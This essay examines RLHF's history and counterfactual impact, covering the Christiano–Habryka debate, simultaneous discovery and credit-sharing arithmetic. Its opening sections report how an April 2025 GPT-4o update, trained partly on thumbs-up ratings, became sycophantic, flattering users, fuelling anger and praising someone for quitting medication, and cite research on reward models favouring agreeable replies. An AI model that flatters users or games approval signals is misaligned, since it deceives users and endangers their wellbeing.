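A failed update to GPT-4o in April 2025 gives the clearest view of human feedback in a recent commercial assistant. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI regularly updated its personality and helpfulness. That February, OpenAI had listed RLHF among its training methods in the GPT-4.5 system card and described those methods as similar to the ones used for GPT-4o. The update, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April, made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear.

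OpenAI admitted that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising someone for giving up their medication and admiring a deliberately absurd business plan. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

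OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had fine-tuned the model on ideal replies written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measured whether replies were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written rules and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data.

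Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Adding a new signal can reverse the result even if the old one stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, by 1.06 to 0.84. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.24 to 1.16. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.67, and reinforcement learning can turn a small lead on either side of that point into a strong tendency.

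Most of OpenAI's checks did not detect the problem. The updated model did well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, which the new signal had trained the model to win. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

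Researchers had described this weakness before. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. A reply's agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one, and reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored such replies higher too. The problem resembles that of the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to hold an object. The eBay translation study had also already found users' ratings unreliable.

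The episode is strong evidence of use, because OpenAI had no reason to invent an embarrassing account of its own training. User ratings can reward new replies only if something predicts how users would rate them, so OpenAI almost certainly trained a model on the thumbs data. Strictly, this signal was not RLHF as defined for InstructGPT, because users rated single replies instead of comparing them. It is closer to the key presses in Knox and Stone's TAMER.

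It is not known how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained with the other changes but without that signal, and it reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode also adds little evidence that the assistants descend from the published method, because a company that had never read the papers but trained its chatbot to please users would probably have made it sycophantic too.

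## Would the method have been adopted anyway, and when?

RLHF would almost certainly have reached commercial assistants without the safety researchers, though later and perhaps in a cruder form. Other groups had most of the pieces by 2022, and any company selling a chatbot had a reason to put them together. Any estimate of the delay is a guess, but one to two years seems reasonable.

### Christiano against Habryka

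The fullest argument about this took place in January 2023, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had written there that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. Both considered faster progress towards dangerous AI harmful, so crediting RLHF with commercial success came close to blaming it.

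Christiano and Habryka disagreed first about whether anyone else would have done the work. Christiano argued that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that OpenAI's safety team had done it before it mattered commercially. Habryka replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had, but Habryka didn't count it because its staff were largely the same people.

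The interval was longer than Habryka remembered, because GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, almost two and a half years before ChatGPT. But Habryka overlooked DeepMind, which had published its RLHF chatbot Sparrow in September 2022. It is doubtful that DeepMind counts as independent. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, writes in his 2026 essay *What just happened?* that DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. Irving started DeepMind's first large language model with Jack Rae in 2020 and then led the work on Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy".

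The best evidence for Habryka's side is that DeepMind's head did not expect RLHF to produce a good chatbot, even though DeepMind was rich, famous for reinforcement learning and had worked on the 2017 experiments. DeepMind might still have used RLHF for chatbots without Irving, because in 2019 Ngo, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic were already using human feedback there to try to make characters in virtual worlds follow written instructions. But Leike and Martic had both worked on the 2017 paper.

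Habryka also remembered, though he said he might be wrong, that Christiano had made a different argument before ChatGPT. If RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it, and they weren't. This argument depends on companies noticing valuable methods quickly. But OpenAI published its three-stage recipe for summaries in 2020, and Google, Meta and Alibaba presented no RLHF chatbot until 2023.

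Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was the person most likely to have done the work anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3, and had similar taste in research, so Christiano thought he would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

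Schulman's later statements support part of Christiano's case. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him and that he and his team switched to language models after GPT-3. But he has also said that he joined in after seeing the safety team's work on summaries, and Christiano had helped suggest WebGPT, the project that ChatGPT grew out of. According to *What just happened?*, Schulman presented WebGPT as alignment work, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and this attracted several safety researchers. One researcher from that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman would very probably have tried reinforcement learning on language models sooner or later, but when he did, he had the safety team's method, some of its people and one of its project ideas.

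Habryka thought the main question was whether cruder methods would have been good enough. Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Habryka replied that good dialogues are hard to produce, and that RLHF gives developers finer control, including over the controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano blamed those failures on underlying models far weaker than GPT-3.5.

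Ngo sides with Habryka, but he misdescribes one of his main pieces of evidence. He cites the finding that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter model that he says had been through supervised fine-tuning. The larger model was GPT-3 with no further training, so the result does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. Hassabis's remark that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot" has the same weakness, since he was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks". Habryka and Ngo also both cite Bing's chatbot, but outsiders do not know how Microsoft trained it.

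The better evidence is mixed. The 73% preference for InstructGPT over the purely supervised model suggests RLHF was worth having. But if Schulman was right that repeated supervised training could have come close to ChatGPT, a popular assistant without RLHF is quite plausible, though it would have taken more work or given worse answers.

### Ten billion dollars, then weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the figure totally unreasonable until Habryka explained it.

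Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, counting spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total varies by about half, or $100–250 billion, from year to year, and that half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of the product-dependent amount, which seemed modest for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano then said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2–5%.

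This calculation does not answer Christiano's other objection, that people had badly underestimated language models and would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the $10 billion forward by a few months instead of creating it, so it is misleading to give the dollar figure without the length of time.

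The two then turned their views into the estimates below, each a guess at how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of one event.

| Who guessed | Sooner by | Because of |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A few days | His own work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 |
| Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks | A 2–5% rise in total AI investment |
| Christiano | Less than a week | The same rise, for one year only |
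| Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | The release of ChatGPT |
| Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | The release of ChatGPT |

Habryka's range is higher because he expected ChatGPT's money to go more directly into building general AI, which he thought would make each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also thought ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race between companies. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when an analyst estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January.

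Christiano added the figure of a few days in a footnote long after publishing the essay. He guessed there that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which put him among the 100 people who had accelerated it most but outside the top ten. The two figures express the same guess, since 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days.

The ChatGPT estimates include the effects of the free website, the dialogue data and the stronger underlying model as well as RLHF. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's range, its share is 4 to 8 weeks, before allowing for the possibility that someone else would have developed it. No row in the table estimates how long RLHF itself would have been delayed. A method could arrive two years late and barely change the date of powerful AI if cruder methods filled in for it.

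### What the dates suggest

The delay to RLHF depends on what one imagines removing from history.

If only Christiano had been missing, the delay might have been short. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 already wanting to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other before a human judge. By Christiano's account, Irving was also more convinced than he was that RLHF should be tried on language models. Irving led the team that did this in 2019, and could presumably have started without Christiano, provided that the 2017 experiments had gone ahead in some form.

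Without OpenAI's papers on text, the idea would have appeared at almost the same time. Translation researchers had trained systems on rewards learned from human judgements in 2018, Jaques and her colleagues had used the KL penalty, and Böhm's team used a learned reward for summaries in the same month as OpenAI's first paper on language models. But academic groups did not have GPT-3 or a staff of 40 labellers. One commenter under *What just happened?* guessed that having an idea is a small part of the difficulty of advancing AI capabilities. RLHF fits that description well, because OpenAI already had the idea when its first attempt at summaries mostly taught GPT-2 to copy.

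More would have changed without the whole line of research and the people behind it. Instruction models would still have appeared, since FLAN, T0 and OpenAI's first commercial one were all trained without RLHF. Google's LaMDA was already ranking its replies by predicted human judgements in January 2022, so a company could have released a chat assistant of this kind at about the time ChatGPT appeared. RLHF would not have appeared until someone used the predicted judgements as a reward for reinforcement learning.

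Google, Meta and Alibaba presented their first RLHF chatbots 12, 16 and 18 months after the InstructGPT paper, but only about 4, 8 and 10 months after ChatGPT. Habryka could point to the years in which these companies didn't use a published method, while Christiano could point to how fast they moved once they knew it would sell. All three companies could read the papers, however, and Meta also used the public comparison data. A company without any of this published work would have needed longer, since even programmers who had the papers later found more than 20 implementation details that mattered.

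If a chatbot trained by imitation had started the boom in early 2023, somebody would probably have combined a reward model with reinforcement learning between late 2023 and early 2025, one to two years after text-davinci-003. The latest plausible date is based on DeepSeek, which by January 2025 was using large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. A company already doing that would need little extra work to add a learned reward for other requests. The estimate could easily be wrong by another year, because researchers who trained models on checkable answers could draw on experience with RLHF and might have started later without it.

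According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview Schulman gave after leaving OpenAI, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. His example was nanoGPT, a small language-model program that one person wrote and one machine can run. A second TeamDay page words this differently, so only the gist of the remark is reliable.

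If Schulman is right, a system can be possible for three or four years before anyone builds it, so a method that would have been adopted "sooner or later" might not have been adopted soon. But full hindsight would include knowing that large-scale pretraining works and how to fine-tune the result, which is much of what researchers discovered in between. Christiano tried RLHF on a language model in 2017, but the prototype was not promising enough to continue.

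### Simultaneous discovery

Christiano told Habryka that they had a lasting difference of outlook. Christiano thought technology depended mostly on underlying conditions, while Habryka thought chance played a larger part. Sociologists have argued about the same question for a century.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They thought inventions become close to inevitable once a society has the parts needed to make them. In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264 such "multiples" that he had studied with Elinor Barber, of which 179 involved two people, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. Merton also argued that discoveries credited to one person would usually have been multiples, but a scientist who reads that a rival has solved a problem stops working on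 it, so nobody hears of the second solution. In a survey that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, more than 60% of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once.

Merton's argument weakens a test that Habryka proposed. Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's. But after 2017, anyone who might have invented the method could read about it instead. We would therefore expect no later inventors, whether or not others had been close to inventing it.

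Published papers also undercount independent discoveries because some researchers keep their ideas private. A member of the ACS research group in Prague commented on the essay *What just happened?* that the group had discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on in early 2023, but did not publish the idea because it would advance capabilities. The essay mentions another researcher, known as Janus, who knew of chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason in steps, more than a year before it became mainstream. Both examples rest on the word of the people involved or their acquaintances.

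Lists of multiples can also exaggerate how often people invented the same thing independently. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped different inventions under one name. The same can happen with RLHF. Google's LaMDA counts as an example if RLHF means "improving a chatbot with a model that predicts human judgements", but not under the strict definition.

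Coincidences would be common even if discoverers worked at random. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 ripe apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each reaching for one. The chance that exactly k hands reach a particular apple is close to

e^(−1) / k!

No one therefore reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the other 264. Price found that Merton's counts roughly fit this pattern, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted related formulas to larger collections.

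In this model, more than a third of the apples stay on the tree even though all of them are ripe, which fits Schulman's view of 2018. When a picker reaches for an apple, the chance that somebody else reached for it too is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With three pickers for every apple, the chance rises to 95%. GPT-3 and then ChatGPT attracted many more researchers to language models, which is a good reason to accept Christiano's claim that RLHF became "increasingly overdetermined" with time, but a weaker reason to think that anyone else was close in 2017.

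### When shares of credit exceed the whole

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion because, if Habryka credited every important event that generously, including OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer, the effects would add up to far more than there was to explain. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects often add up to more than the total. If two founders each would not have started a company without the other, each can claim credit for the whole company, so their claims add up to two companies.

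Suppose a popular assistant needs a strong language model, a training method and a free website, each supplied by a different team. Replacing any one of these parts takes 12 months, so each team can truthfully claim that the launch would have come 12 months later without it. These claims add up to 36 months, but removing all three teams would delay the launch by only 12 months, because other people could replace all three parts at the same time.

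Shares can also add up to less than the total effect. Suppose two teams are working on the same method, and team A is a month ahead of team B. Removing team A alone would delay the method by one month, and removing team B alone would not delay it. Removing both would delay it by 24 months, but their shares add up to only one month.

| Case | Each team's own effect | Sum | Effect of removing everyone |
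|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, all needed | 12, 12 and 12 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Two rivals | 1 and 0 months | 1 month | 24 months |

The Shapley value, a rule economists use to divide credit, always gives shares that add up to the total. It averages what each team contributes over every order in which the teams could join. In the rivals' case, team A saves 24 months if it joins first and 1 month if it joins second, so its share is 12.5 months. Team B saves 23 months if it joins first and none if it joins second, so its share is 11.5 months. The shares add up to 24 months, but they no longer show what would have happened without one of the teams.

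RLHF resembles both cases. ChatGPT needed a strong model and an easy interface as well as human feedback, so people can honestly give any one of them most of the credit. *What just happened?* also criticizes safety researchers for excusing their work by saying someone else would do it, when that person would most likely have been another safety researcher with the same excuse. This is like the example of the two rivals, where each team can truthfully say it sped things up by a month at most, although together they sped things up by two years.

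Christiano also found a statistical defence of Habryka's figure. When many independent causes push a total up or down, their variances add, and the sizes of their effects do not. Suppose investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each contribute a standard deviation of $10 billion, because

√(100 × 10²) = 100

The sizes of the individual effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the overall variation, because increases and decreases partly cancel out. An effect of $10 billion is therefore not absurd just because many other events could have had effects as large.

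### Did being early do good or harm?

Both, if the method really came sooner. Every month gained gave safety researchers another month to study models trained on human feedback, and gave companies another month to sell them. In the simplest case,

net effect = T × (b − c)

where T is the number of months gained, b is the benefit to safety research per month, and c is the harm from faster commercialisation per month. If RLHF was about to happen anyway, T is small, and the benefit shrinks along with the harm. A commenter on Ngo's essay accused people who ignore this of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which only the good effects count as their own doing. When someone put a similar point to Christiano in 2023, suggesting that inevitable work must be neutral, he replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters.

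To defend the work, he has to show that b is larger than c. On the benefit, he argued that researchers needed a basic solution to study before they could work productively on harder problems. Debate and other plans for supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to judge use the same machinery as RLHF. The dates also give him some support, since OpenAI measured over-optimisation in a language model in 2020, two years before millions of people were using one trained with RLHF.

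But the further research went slowly, which Christiano himself considered the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. He had expected debate and similar methods to begin working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work also did badly on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something better suited to small models. Ngo, who is harsher, says that to a first approximation "this next thing never came", and he knows of only two attempts at principled research of this kind at OpenAI, neither of which went far. That is too strong for the field as a whole, since Anthropic has a team working on it, whose leader was among those who replied to him.

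On the possible harms of RLHF, Christiano thought that it mainly made models more useful and added little to the abilities that make AI dangerous. He compared avoiding it to opposing improvements in the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He also warned that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest when they noticed their mistake, so some of the time gained would be lost. He thought that people noticing AI's potential earlier did little harm, because so few people were working on safety in 2018 that a week then mattered less than a week in later years.

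*What just happened?* attacks the overhang argument as too convenient. Work done early usually leaves more time for further work, so progress compounds. Safety researchers had used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left hardly anything to slow progress later. The best remaining defence was that the supply of computer chips would still limit progress. Ngo considers that defence no longer tenable in practice, because many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly through better software alone. He doesn't expect this to happen, but argues that people who do can't also rely on a shortage of chips. He is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, but he accuses people who meant to put safety ahead of capabilities of doing the reverse and then failing to discuss it honestly.

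The two agree that RLHF itself is a secondary concern. Christiano wrote that the strongest case for harm concerned safety-minded people helping to train language models at all. Ngo reports that Dario Amodei justified scaling up from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in significant part as a way to help safety research, which needed models good enough for people to give feedback on. Irving recalled that when OpenAI's early models would not follow instructions, the team's answer was "let's just make the language models stronger". Ngo says Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company. Amodei also had other reasons, including a wish to stay ahead of China. But if the hope of using human feedback made GPT-3 arrive even slightly sooner, some of the research's effect on the market came from larger models, and would have occurred even if OpenAI had never trained a product with RLHF.
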